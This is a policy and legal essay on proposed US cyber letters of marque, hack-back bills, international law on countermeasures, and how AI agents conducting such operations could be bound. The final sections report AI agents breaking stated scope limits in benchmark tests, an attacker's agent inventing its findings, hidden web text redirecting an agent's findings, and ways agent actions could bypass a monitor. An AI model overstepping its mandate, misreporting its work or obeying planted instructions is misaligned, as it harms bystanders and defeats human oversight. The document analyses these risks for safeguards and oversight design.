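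Under the bill, the holder of a letter would forfeit some or all of the bond for breaking its terms, but the bill does not direct any of that money to the people harmed. The 1812 bond also secured a promise to pay for damage.

The holder must keep a log of all its activities and the assets it seizes, but need not swear to the log or give it to anyone. Under the 1812 act, commanders who faked or neglected their journals forfeited $1,000, half of which went to whoever informed on them. The bill has no comparable penalty, although the president could write one into a letter.

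**Operations beyond computers.** If Congress also authorized traditional letters of marque, the holder of a cyber letter could operate at sea, on land, in the air or in space, as far as the president allowed. Lee had already introduced a bill for traditional letters against drug cartels, the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. If both bills became law, a hacking company could become eligible to send out armed ships, which would make the Paris Declaration directly relevant.

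### Who would keep $10 million

Suppose a company with a letter enters one of the gang's rented servers, finds the key to a wallet and moves $10 million in cryptocurrency to its own wallet. The president may require the company to pay the government up to 15 percent, or $1.5 million, to fund bounties for future operations. An informant without a letter may receive up to 5 percent of the total, or $500,000. The bill doesn't clearly allocate the rest.

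On one reading, the company keeps what remains after the 15 percent levy. This fits the bill's stated purpose of paying for private action on the model of historic privateering, and Lee's description, in a statement from his office (2026), of hackers "splitting the profits with the federal government". The levy would also make little sense if the government already owned everything.

But under another clause, "any funds recovered through cyber operations" and not spent on bounties or informants "shall be deposited into the Crime Victims Fund". Read literally, that clause covers the other $8.5 million, so the company would earn only the bounty the president offered.

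The table assumes that the full levy is collected and that the full informant's reward is paid out of it. In the second column, the company receives the remaining $1 million of the levy as its bounty.

| Who receives it | Company keeps what the levy leaves | Unspent funds go to the Crime Victims Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $8.5 million | $1 million |
| Informant | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
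| Later bounties, or the Crime Victims Fund if unspent | $1 million | None |
| Crime Victims Fund directly | None | $8.5 million |

The first reading seems closer to what Lee intended, but the second better fits the wording of the deposit clause. A company would want to know which is right before spending a year pursuing a gang. The bill also lets the president pay bounties from recovered funds and sets no maximum, so even on the second reading the company's share could be much larger than $1 million.

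The people who lost the money would not get it back under either reading. One of the bill's purposes is "to facilitate the return of stolen funds to American victims", but no clause gives a victim a claim to particular coins, and the Crime Victims Fund mostly supports general programmes for victims of crime. Under the 1812 act, if a privateer recaptured a ship that the enemy had taken from an American or a friendly foreigner, the owner got it back after paying a reasonable reward, and a court could set the amount if the two sides disagreed. Under that rule, most of the $10 million would go back to the gang's victims.

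The wallet may also contain money that never belonged to the gang. If it is a currency exchange's shared wallet, $3 million of it might belong to ordinary customers in country B. A prize court would have let them prove their claims before the company was paid. The bill provides no such hearing, even though its findings cite Congress's constitutional power to make "Rules concerning Captures on Land and Water".

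### The 2025 bill and the prospects for all three

Representative David Schweikert, another Republican, had introduced an even looser bill, H.R. 4988, in August 2025. According to his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), it would allow "limited, targeted commissions" under federal oversight. He cited the $16 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024, up a third from 2023, and argued that existing tools could not keep pace.

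The bill, officially the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, is much broader than that description. It would let private parties use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property abroad. The president would have to find that the targets belong to a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime and are responsible for aggression against the United States. The bill defines "criminal enterprise" to include foreign governments. It requires a bond and "suitable instructions", but no log, public registry or court, and it has no rules for dividing seized property.

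In *Modern-day privateers*, a supporter told Combs that the country would "get more capability for less" and that worries about people going rogue were overdone because "people go rogue all the time already". The second argument is weak because the main worry about letters of marque is that someone who goes rogue would now have a government commission. Combs also notes that other countries might see the operations as violating their sovereignty.

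None of the three bills has made visible progress. The Senate referred S. 5000 to its Foreign Relations Committee, and in July PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 5000 (119th) Congressional Activities*, showed no committee work on it. According to PolicySoup, H.R. 4988 was still with the House Foreign Affairs Committee in September, after more than a year. Hardy wrote that month that Lee's bill was "going nowhere", and there is no sign that it or its House companion has moved since. All three bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them before then.

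### What changes if the privateer is an AI agent

The 2026 bill would grant letters of marque to people or companies. An AI agent couldn't hold one, but a holder could use agents to do the work. The bill lets the president issue guidance on who qualifies for a letter but doesn't require rules on the tools holders use.

The 1812 act suggests a way to fill that gap. Its commissions depended on a description of the ship, and officers checked the guns and crew before each new voyage. A letter for a company using agents could likewise name the AI model, its version, its tools and the number of copies that may run at once. If the company replaced the model, it would need a new inspection, because the old model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the new one would behave.

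Prize courts also relied on witnesses. In the *Amiable Nancy* case, the judges knew that the boarding party had seen valid papers because Lathrop testified against his own lieutenant. An agent working alone has no colleague to testify against it. A court could ask the agent why it chose a wallet, but its answer might not match what it did. The attackers' agent in the 2025 espionage campaign sometimes invented its findings. Records made by separate software would be better evidence. They should include what the agent knew about the wallet's owner when it acted, and someone other than the company should keep a copy, since the company has money at stake.

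The ban on companies "knowingly" conducting operations against US citizens or entities would be especially hard to apply. If an agent empties an American's wallet by mistake, a court that regards the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, would presumably ask what the company's employees knew. The agent chose the wallet, so they may have known nothing about it. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but not people who are merely careless. A company that checked its agent's targets thoroughly could therefore be easier to catch breaking the ban than one that hardly looked.

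The older test avoids this problem. Privateer owners in 1812 could owe damages for a capture made without probable cause, whether or not they knew the ship was neutral. If the same test applied to an AI agent, liability would depend on whether the evidence the agent had collected gave reasonable grounds for the seizure. The test would also protect foreigners, whom the "knowingly" clause leaves out.

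Agents would also remove a practical limit on captures. A privateer normally had to put some of its crew aboard each prize to sail it to port, so it could take only a few before it ran short. An agent could empty hundreds of wallets in an afternoon. If the company kept 85 percent of the contents and faced no lawsuits, it would have good reason to let the agent act on weak evidence.

A modern prize court could restore some restraint without slowing the agent down, because it would rule after the seizure but before the company was paid, as the old courts did. The agent would move coins directly into a wallet controlled by the court, which would publish a notice, hear claims and release the company's share only if the seizure was justified. Foreign owners might be reluctant to appear, and some of the coins would lose value while the case was pending. The method would also work only for seizures,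 since the court would have nothing to give back if an agent wiped the hospital's server.

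## What international law allows states to do and to delegate

A letter of marque or written approval from the U.S. government may protect a company in an American court, but neither binds country B. If an American contractor disables the two rented servers there, B can complain that the United States has acted on its territory without permission. The United States could answer that the operation broke no obligation it owed to B. Otherwise, it would need a legal excuse for the breach, the best known of which is the state countermeasure.

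### The rules on state countermeasures

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in August 2001. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the full text. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty.

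Suppose B's own intelligence service had disabled computers at American power companies, in breach of international law. Article 22 would excuse the United States for breaking into that service's servers in return, if it met the conditions in articles 49 to 53:

- The United States may act only against B, the state that wronged it, and only to make B stop and repair the harm. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
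- It must first call on B to meet its obligations, tell B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate.
- The response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are involved.
- As far as possible, the response must let the United States go back to respecting its own obligations afterwards.
- It must end as soon as B has complied. The United States must also suspend it if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

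Some obligations apply no matter what B has done. A state countermeasure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It also may not interfere with diplomatic archives, so an American agent could not copy files from B's embassy. Just Security notes that it is far from straightforward to calibrate a cyber operation precisely enough to stay below the level of force.

Two disputes show how judges and arbitrators assess proportionality. In the 1970s France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its route from the American west coast to Paris. The United States moved in response to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles, a financially harsher measure. Arbitrators accepted it in 1978 because they weighed the principle at stake as well as the losses. In the second dispute, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam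 project. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

A state that strikes back at the wrong country has no legal excuse, even if its evidence looked convincing. If the United States hit B's servers and the attack turned out to have come from country D, the United States would have wronged B. In the prize courts of 1812, by contrast, a privateer did not owe damages for seizing a neutral ship if he had probable cause.

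Rules 20 to 25 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, apply these conditions to cyber operations. Nineteen international lawyers wrote the manual in a project led by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre, according to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*. It records the experts' opinions and is not legally binding. A third edition is still in preparation, according to *Marko Milanovic*, Just Security's profile of one of its general editors. The CCDCOE has invited experts to suggest changes based on what states have done since the 2017 edition.

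Governments have meanwhile published their own views. An online legal database now tracks positions from 35 states, the African Union and the European Union, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity* (2025). Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* lists sixteen states that accept countermeasures in cyberspace, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. China has been more cautious.

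Governments disagree about whether a state may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally. Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves the question open. Estonia said in 2019 that states should be able to help in this way, and France said the same year that current law did not allow it. The answer matters to small countries, which may have a good legal claim but lack the hackers to take countermeasures themselves.

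### How a company's act becomes the state's own

Article 49 gives the right to take countermeasures to "an injured State", and rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual does too. A hacked company does not have this right, so it cannot exercise it or sell it. It can ask its government to act, and the manual's experts accepted that the government may then hire a private firm, even a foreign one, to carry out the response. The firm's operation would have to meet every condition that binds the state, including a prior demand to the responsible state.

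A company's conduct can become a state's own in three main ways. Lawyers call this legal attribution. Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to use governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Only its use of that authority counts, so a railway company with its own police force acts for the state when it arrests somebody but not when it sells tickets. Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under article 11, conduct also becomes a state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it, though public praise alone is probably not enough.

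The degree of control needed under article 8 came up in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had paid and supported the contra rebels, but the court refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed abuses.

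Under these rules, the hack-back bill of 2019 would have left the government with the least responsibility of the American proposals, because it gave the government the least control. Article 5 does not cover laws that merely permit self-help by citizens, so a company using the bill's defence would have acted for itself, and B could have accused the United States only of failing to restrain the company. Under the August 2026 programme, the government approves and directs each operation, so article 8 almost certainly applies. Article 5 probably applies too, as it would to a company holding a letter of marque.

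A state usually cannot escape responsibility by showing that its contractor disobeyed. If article 5 applies, article 7 makes the state responsible for the company's official conduct even when the company exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. Responsibility under article 8 depends more on the facts. The state is responsible for conduct that was incidental to the mission, but may not be responsible for conduct that clearly went beyond it, unless the state had effective control of the operation.

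Suppose the American directors approve an operation against the rented servers in country B, and the contractor's AI agent enters the hospital's server in country C. The company may lose the protection of the CFAA exception under US law because nobody approved that entry. The entry may still count as an American act against C under international law, so the company and the United States could both be held responsible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) asks how much discretion companies will have within an approved operation, and the answer will affect both risks.

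The 2001 articles refer to persons and entities and do not mention software. The simplest reading is that an agent is a tool and its acts are attributable to whoever uses it. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume published by the CCDCOE, found that lawyers had mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. The Tallinn Manual mentions that some software can run by itself but does not examine the legal consequences. Such software already existed in 2010, when the Stuxnet worm was discovered in the control systems of an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet needed human help to get inside but then manipulated data without further instructions. A state that released it could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that the worm acted on its own.

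### Political promises on proxies and hacking back

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a political commitment, that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" with information technology, and a later group repeated this in 2021. The commitment limits what proxies may do but does not forbid hiring them, so a contractor may lawfully do anything that the state could lawfully do with its own staff.

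The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in November 2018, deals with companies more directly. Its supporters promise to take steps to prevent private parties from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". The United States joined in November 2021. The promise is not legally binding, and its wording could allow companies to hack back on behalf of a government.

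A hack-back law like the 2019 bill would contradict the Paris Call almost word for word. The August programme is arguably consistent with it, because the government approves each operation for its own law enforcement purposes. But if a victim paid a company to propose targets, the company would be serving the victim's purposes as well as the government's, and the Paris Call has no rule for mixed cases.

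### Why criminal gangs fall into a gap

In the four-server example, nobody knows whether a government backs the ransomware gang that started the attack. If none does, no state has attacked the email company, and the United States has no wrongdoing state to take countermeasures against. The gang owes the United States no obligations under the law of state responsibility. B has rights under that law and may have done nothing wrong.

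The August memorandum widens this gap because it requires officials to assume that a gang is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That assumption makes an operation easier to approve in Washington, but it also makes it harder to use the simplest justification for entering B's territory, which is that the gang's attack was B's own act.

The two tests don't match exactly, though. The memorandum's test is whether a government wholly operates the *group*, while article 8's is whether a government instructed or controlled the particular *conduct*. A gang that usually steals for itself but carried out one attack on B's orders could qualify for the programme, and that attack could still be legally attributable to B. The United States could then take countermeasures against B, provided it had the evidence and had made its demand. To respond to an ordinary theft by the same gang,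 the United States would need another justification, or an argument that none is required.

### Whether entering a server breaks a rule at all

If copying files from a server in another country breaks no international obligation, the United States needs no legal justification for doing it. States agree that they may not intervene coercively in one another's internal affairs, but disabling a gang's servers usually doesn't coerce a government. They disagree about whether sovereignty is also a rule in its own right, which a state can break merely by acting on a computer in another country.

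Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that current law contained no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on intervention. France, however, said in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state may breach its sovereignty. The African Union agreed in 2024 that a state's unauthorized access to systems in another state is unlawful however little harm it causes. The US Defense Department's top lawyer said in 2020 that state practice did not support a general ban on cyber operations in another state without its consent, though he accepted that sovereignty was relevant to them.

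Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual falls in between. Its experts agreed that physical damage breaches sovereignty, and broadly agreed that a loss of function does too if somebody has to repair or replace equipment. They could not agree on whether less serious effects count. Under that approach, the agent could probably copy the stolen messages from B's servers without breaching sovereignty, and might be able to erase them. Disabling the servers so thoroughly that the hosting company had to rebuild them would probably be a breach.

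However, the manual treats police work more strictly. A state may enforce the law on another state's territory only if that state consents or a special rule applies. In an example very close to this case, a state takes over a botnet's control servers abroad, without consent, to gather evidence for a prosecution. The experts considered that a breach of sovereignty even if it damaged nothing.

This is a problem for the August programme, which relies on law enforcement powers to fit within the CFAA's exception. The more an operation resembles police work, the stronger the company's defence in an American court, but also the stronger B's complaint. By the same reasoning, the French police should have had Peru's permission when they made the Retadup worm destroy itself on computers there.

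### Consent, due diligence and necessity

**Consent** solves most of the problem. Under article 20, B's government can permit the operation, and the United States then does not wrong B as long as it stays within the terms. The hospital in country C can't give this consent because it does not represent C, though its agreement would help under C's hacking laws. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has a narrow exception that lets one member state's authorities obtain data stored in another with the voluntary consent of a person who may lawfully disclose it, but the exception does not cover disabling or deleting anything. Governments that trust each other could agree in advance on quick procedures for giving consent, which would help with servers in friendly countries but not in those that shelter gangs.

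**Due diligence** gives states a legal basis for responding to a government that ignores attacks from its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber operations with serious consequences for another state. If B knew about such an operation and could feasibly have stopped it, B's failure to act would be the wrong that justifies a countermeasure.

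The hospital example shows the limits of this argument. Country C has probably done nothing wrong yet, because it doesn't know that the gang is using the server, and the manual's experts did not think states had to monitor all the networks on their territory. If the United States tells C about the gang and C does nothing for weeks, that conclusion no longer holds, because C then has the knowledge that its duty depends on. The warning could also serve as the demand that must come before a countermeasure.

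It would be inconsistent for the United States to use this argument against B. In 2021 it said that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, and several other governments also doubt that such a duty is binding. Even if the United States changed its position, a theft from one email company might not be serious enough to trigger the duty.

**Necessity**, under article 25, allows a state to break an obligation to another state if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and the state that acts must not have contributed substantially to the danger. Necessity can apply even if no state has done wrong, and even if the attackers remain unknown. In 1967, after trying other methods, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign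 tanker wrecked outside its territorial waters, to burn oil that threatened its coast, and nobody protested.

Most ransomware falls far short of this standard. An attack like the one that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in May 2022 might meet it, but the government would still have to show that it had no lawful alternative, even a slower or more expensive one. The theft of the email company's messages would not qualify. If doctors in C depended on the hospital's server, shutting it down would probably fail the test, no matter how badly the United States needed it shut down. Stroppa found that only a few states had included necessity in their published positions, and France insists that each use of it requires a political decision.

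Self-defence is even less likely to apply, since it requires an armed attack. According to Stroppa, no state or international organization had publicly described a cyber operation as an armed attack. Governments also disagree about whether a state may defend itself against private groups in a country that did not send them. The August programme excludes operations that amount to a use of force, so self-defence would be of little use to it.

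| Justification | Rented servers in country B | Hospital server in country C |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure for the attack itself | Only if the attack was legally B's own | No, because C attacked nobody |
| Countermeasure for failed due diligence | Possible if B knew and did nothing | Possible only if C ignores a warning |
| Consent | If B's government agrees | If C's government agrees |
| Necessity | Only to avert a grave and imminent danger | Hardly ever, if patients depend on the server |

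Even when one of these justifications succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material losses. If the United States had a valid plea of necessity, C could still ask it to pay for replacing the hospital's server.

The virtual machine in the American cloud raises fewer of these questions because it is on American territory. Foreign governments would have much weaker grounds to object, though the provider's foreign customers could still lose service.

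### What an AI agent would have to judge

States are already investing in software for this kind of work. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Australia is paying for AI-enabled autonomous cyber tools. Stroppa concludes that such tools could not yet meet the rules on countermeasures, necessity or self-defence without human help. She would cautiously allow them to use retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful. Refusing connections from B to American government websites would normally qualify.

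The first difficulty is that an agent may respond before its state has demanded that the wrongdoer stop. Article 52 lets a state take "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights without first giving notice of them or offering to negotiate, but the state must still call on the wrongdoer to comply. Stroppa infers that an agent might not be entitled to respond at once even in an emergency, unless the state had already made its demand. The text of the articles supports this inference, but some scholars doubt that customary law requires a demand at all, and Britain has said that it need not always give advance notice of a response.

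In a long campaign, the United States could make one demand to B early on and let an agent respond to later attacks in the same campaign. This would not work for a first attack by an unknown state. Having the agent send a demand automatically and strike a second later would also be of little use, since the demand is meant to give the other government a chance to comply.

Someone also has to decide which state is responsible. An agent can trace internet addresses and compare malicious code, but legal attribution may depend on who gave the gang its orders, and the evidence for that could be an intercepted phone call that was never shared with the agent. Officials could decide beforehand and tell the agent to treat attacks by a named group as attacks by B. The agent would then only have to recognize the group, which is still hard when attackers write new tools for every target and work through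 hijacked servers.

Stroppa argues that software can't judge proportionality because the judgement depends on the importance of the rights involved as well as the amount of damage. She was describing tools much less capable than today's agents, which can write a plausible legal analysis in seconds. That weakens her point about what software can express, but the analysis may still be wrong, and the state bears the risk if it is. An agent may also know too little about a machine to predict the effects of stopping it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises the same worry about the August programme, which could have cascading effects on shared cloud services.

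A more workable approach is for officials to decide beforehand how much harm would be proportionate. They might let the agent disable two listed servers for up to 48 hours, and require it to ask again before doing anything else. The agent would then check whether its actions stayed within that limit, which software does better than weighing rights. But the limit could come to allow disproportionate harm if B began to cooperate or somebody moved a clinic's records onto one of the servers.

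Deletion is harder to justify than disruption, though the articles do not ban it. They require a state to act "as far as possible" in a way that lets it resume its obligations, and the United States could resume respecting B's sovereignty after wiping a server. But permanent damage can look like punishment. Switching the servers off is legally safer if it would put the same pressure on B. Saving a complete copy before erasing anything would make deletion partly reversible, but it would also mean collecting a great deal of data, some of which may belong to other people.

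Deletion also fits poorly with the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to make *B* comply, because wiping the gang's tools may end the attack without putting any pressure on B's government. An American lawyer could argue that the operation makes up for B's failure to act, but the articles describe countermeasures only as a way to induce a state to comply.

Finally, the agent has to stop when the law requires it. If B's police seized the two servers at noon and B agreed to repair the harm, an agent still attacking them at one o'clock would put the United States in breach of international law. The agent would not learn of the agreement from the servers, so the foreign ministry would need a reliable way to reach the agent's operator, who would need a reliable way to halt it.

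### Civilians who launch agents in wartime

In an armed conflict, civilians who conduct cyber operations may become lawful targets. The law of war protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Those who take part also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for ordinary acts of war. A company's operation against a criminal gang in peacetime does not raise this issue, but the same company might also work for a government at war.

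Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three conditions. First, it must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. Second, it must be designed to help one side against the other. Third, it must cause the harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm.

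*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) tests the third condition on three imagined hackers. The first belongs to the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer force that gathered about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of the government's call in February 2022. He uses a language model to help write an attack program and then launches it himself. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both cause the harm directly. The third gives a team of agents a goal and lets them pursue it on their own.

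Saito and colleagues argue that the third hacker falls outside the test. The software makes the decisive choices after he has gone, so many causal steps follow his act, and no other person acts later in a way that could make it part of a joint operation. The guidance would therefore class him with weapons scientists, who keep their protection because their contribution is indirect. Saito and colleagues think this result conflicts with the rule's purpose of identifying civilians who personally join the fighting.

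The guidance may handle AI agents better than Saito and colleagues suggest. It already counts laying a mine as direct participation, though the mine explodes later on its own, and it allows computer attacks to qualify at any distance. Saito and colleagues reply that a person who lays a mine has fixed the important decisions in advance, while an agent makes new ones. That distinction is fair when someone types "weaken the enemy's logistics", but much less convincing when someone names a military server and leaves only the method to the agent. They propose measuring how much the person decided at launch, and found that existing technical tools for governing AI do not record this.

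The law is just as unclear about how long the person remains a target. Someone who launches an agent and goes to bed would be protected from attack again within minutes if participation lasts only while somebody is typing, but could be a lawful target all night if it lasts as long as the agent keeps attacking.

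## How a human approval would bind an AI agent

A judge's order, a director's written approval or a letter of marque binds an AI agent only if somebody turns it into a mandate and ensures that the agent stays within its limits, even when breaking them would bring the agent closer to its goal.

### What a mandate has to contain

If the two executive directors of the August 2026 programme approve an operation against the rented servers in country B, the agent's mandate needs at least six terms, each precise enough for software to check.

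| Term | Loose wording | Wording that software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Target test | The gang's servers | Two listed addresses, each found running the gang's control software within the past hour |
| Permitted acts | Disrupt the gang | Copy one named folder and stop one named program; delete nothing |
| Newly found machines | Follow the trail | Record the address, tell the operator, make no connection |
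| Time limit | Until the threat is over | 48 hours from a stated start, after which the agent's passwords stop working |
| Stop conditions | If anything goes wrong | An unexpected file, signs of another user, or five minutes without contact with the operator |
| Log | Keep good records | Separate software records every command and sends the government a copy; the agent can edit neither |

The target test is the hardest to write. A security firm that tests a client's defences gets its list of targets from the client, who owns them. The email company has to infer its list from the attack, and nobody on the other side will correct a mistake. Checking for the gang's software helps if an address has changed hands, but it doesn't rule out the hospital's server, which runs the same software. Evidence of who owns a server has to come from elsewhere, such as the hosting company, preferably before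 the directors approve anything.

Putting these terms in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models 30 simulated hacking assignments in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaking a stated limit. In one, it had to find a code in a restricted support ticket without changing who owned the ticket. The models kept to the limits in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs. Most real work puts less pressure on an agent, because the agent can usually finish without breaking the rules. But the email company's agent could easily end up in the same position, for instance if the stolen messages are on a server it isn't allowed to enter. In the tests, a formal brief with sections on scope and rules of engagement made no consistent difference compared with a casual message, so careful legal drafting may help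 a court interpret the mandate later more than it helps keep the agent within its limits.

A firmer method is to put a separate program, called a monitor, between the agent and the network. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) sets out rules for one. Before each action, the monitor checks that the target is in scope, that the mandate allows this type of action, that no other clause forbids it, that the agent has not used up its budget, and that any findings go only to an approved recipient.

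In their example, a client lets an agent test every site under example.com, using at most 10,000 read-only requests. One of those sites redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which looks related but is outside the scope, so the monitor blocks the next request. If hidden text on a web page tells the agent to send its findings to a stranger, the monitor blocks that too. This protection is important against a ransomware gang, which could plant similar text on its own servers.

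David and colleagues proved that every action the monitor lets through complies with the mandate, whatever the AI model's goal. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each one correctly. It doesn't cover time windows, which is one reason to use passwords that expire. It also doesn't cover errors in the mandate. If the directors list the hospital's address by mistake, the monitor will let the agent in every time.

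The assumption that every action passes through the monitor is also less reliable for offensive countermeasures. If an agent leaves a program running on the gang's server, that program can act from there without passing through a monitor on the company's own network. A mandate should therefore forbid leaving self-running code behind, or allow only code that the government has tested in advance.

### When the agent finds a fifth server

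On one of the rented servers, the agent finds a file with the address of a fifth control server. The August memorandum requires the directors' written approval "before action may be taken", so whether the agent may proceed depends on what they approved.

Under **approval of each action**, the agent asks to enter the fifth server and an employee at the company clicks "accept". That isn't enough, because the two directors have to approve the entry. Even a closely supervised agent would have to wait for them, although the employee's check could still prevent accidents on the servers the directors had already approved.

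Under **approval of an operation**, the answer depends on how the company described its targets. If the package listed two addresses, the fifth server is off limits. If the agent enters it anyway, the company must "cease such operation" once it finds out, which arguably means stopping work on the approved servers too. A package could instead cover every machine that meets a test, such as being outside the United States and sending commands to the gang's known malware. The directors could then say they had approved the fifth server in advance. The text probably allows this, because it requires them to review every *package* and doesn't mention every machine. But the FBI's PlugX command worked only on infected machines, and an agent that breaks in through a software flaw would lack that safeguard.

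A **standing mandate** to strike back at any future attacker would almost certainly break the rule, because the directors would not have seen a package for that attacker. A company might come close to such a mandate by proposing a year-long operation against a named gang, with a broad target test. The memorandum's public text sets no maximum duration or number of machines. The operating procedures should set both, or the directors' review could become a formality.

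The rule also leaves some doubt about what counts as "action". Reading the fifth server's address in a file on an approved server is part of the approved operation. It is less clear whether the agent may send the fifth server a harmless message to see if it answers, and a cautious mandate would forbid it.

Software and people could share the task of deciding whether a new machine fits the approved description. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a separate model that compares each new machine with the written scope and estimates the probability that it falls inside. Clear cases get an automatic answer, and doubtful ones, such as those with a probability of 0.55, go to a person. This works well when the scope is a list of names that the owner supplied, but less well for the fifth server, because the model could assign a high probability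 that the machine matches the description while lacking the information that it belongs to a school.

Waiting for the directors could be dangerous if the fifth server is about to attack a power company at three in the morning. The memorandum requires a participating company to report an imminent attack on critical infrastructure immediately, but its public text has no emergency exception to prior approval. Japan's law has one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a much older example involving a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could mobilize fifty or more armoured soldiers only if his half of the tally matched the ruler's, except when beacon fires signalled an emergency. A modern exception could allow only the temporary disabling of a server and require a report to the directors within the hour.

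### Fifteen innocent servers, or 340 hours

The figures in this calculation and the next are illustrative. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 suspect servers, of which 700 are the gang's own and 300 are hijacked. It picks out 95 percent of the gang's servers and wrongly marks 5 percent of the hijacked ones as the gang's.

| | Listed as targets | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang's own servers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
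| Hijacked servers | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

About 2 percent of the 680 targets are innocent, which means breaking into 15 bystanders' computers, any of which could be a hospital's. The share also depends heavily on the mix of servers. If 700 of the 1,000 were hijacked and only 300 belonged to the gang, the same agent would list 320 targets, of which 35, or about 11 percent, would be innocent. The directors can therefore learn little from an advertised 95 percent success rate about how many bystanders the agent will hit.

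Now suppose a person spends 30 minutes checking each of the 680 targets. The review takes 340 hours, or eight and a half working weeks for one person and most of a week for a team of ten. If the reviewers catch 12 of the 15 mistakes, they spend about 28 hours for each innocent server they spare. Many server owners would think that worthwhile, but a government that wants large-scale operations may not.

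The company could make the review much faster by grouping the 680 targets into 20 packages of 34 servers each. At 30 minutes a package, the directors would finish in ten hours and comply with the written-approval rule. But they would spend less than a minute on each server, which is far too little time to find out who owns it.

Another option is to review only the targets the agent is least sure about. Checking the 100 most doubtful ones would take 50 hours and would catch most of the mistakes if most of them are in that group. But attackers can plant false evidence. Chris Nyhuis, who runs the security company Vigilant, points out in Techstrong TV's *Federal Cyber Hack-Back Plan Raises Attribution Risks* that investigators have published so much about how known groups work that anyone can imitate them. A good imitation would make the agent confident about the wrong target, so that target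 would not be reviewed.

Slow review can cause mistakes too, because a server may change hands before a reviewer approves it as a target. The agent should check each machine again just before acting.

How much the delay matters depends on the operation. If a server is flooding a hospital with traffic, 340 hours is too long to wait. But Nyhuis expects that a well-prepared operation against a gang could take six or eight months, most of it spent learning about the target, and he warns that moving faster will cause more collateral damage. A week of review would add little to that time. The argument for letting agents act without review is much stronger for stopping an attack in progress than for the planned campaigns that the August programme seems designed for.

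### Eight guardrails for the August programme

In August 2026, Theo Bearman proposed eight guardrails in Just Security for any AI agents used in the programme. He drew on a report by his colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, about how operators might lose control of such agents. An agent may pursue its goal in ways nobody wanted, an adversary may take it over, or several agents may go wrong together.

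| Guardrail | What it could prevent or reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on realistic simulated networks | Agents that ignore limits or interfere with each other | A simulation doesn't show who owns a real server |
| Certification by officials, with notice to Congress | Use of agents that no senior official has examined | Out of date once the company changes the model |
| Monitoring in real time | Agents that stray or follow an adversary's instructions | Useless unless someone can react in time |
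| Means to constrain an agent or shut it down, with training | Further damage after someone notices a problem | Cannot restore what the agent has erased |
| Tamper-proof logs | Disputes about what happened, and repeated mistakes | Most of the benefit comes after the damage |
| A narrower set of targets | Escalation, and operations with little benefit | Limits which groups to attack, not which machines |
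| Stronger penalties for companies | Carelessness by companies | Pays the victim nothing unless the rules say so |
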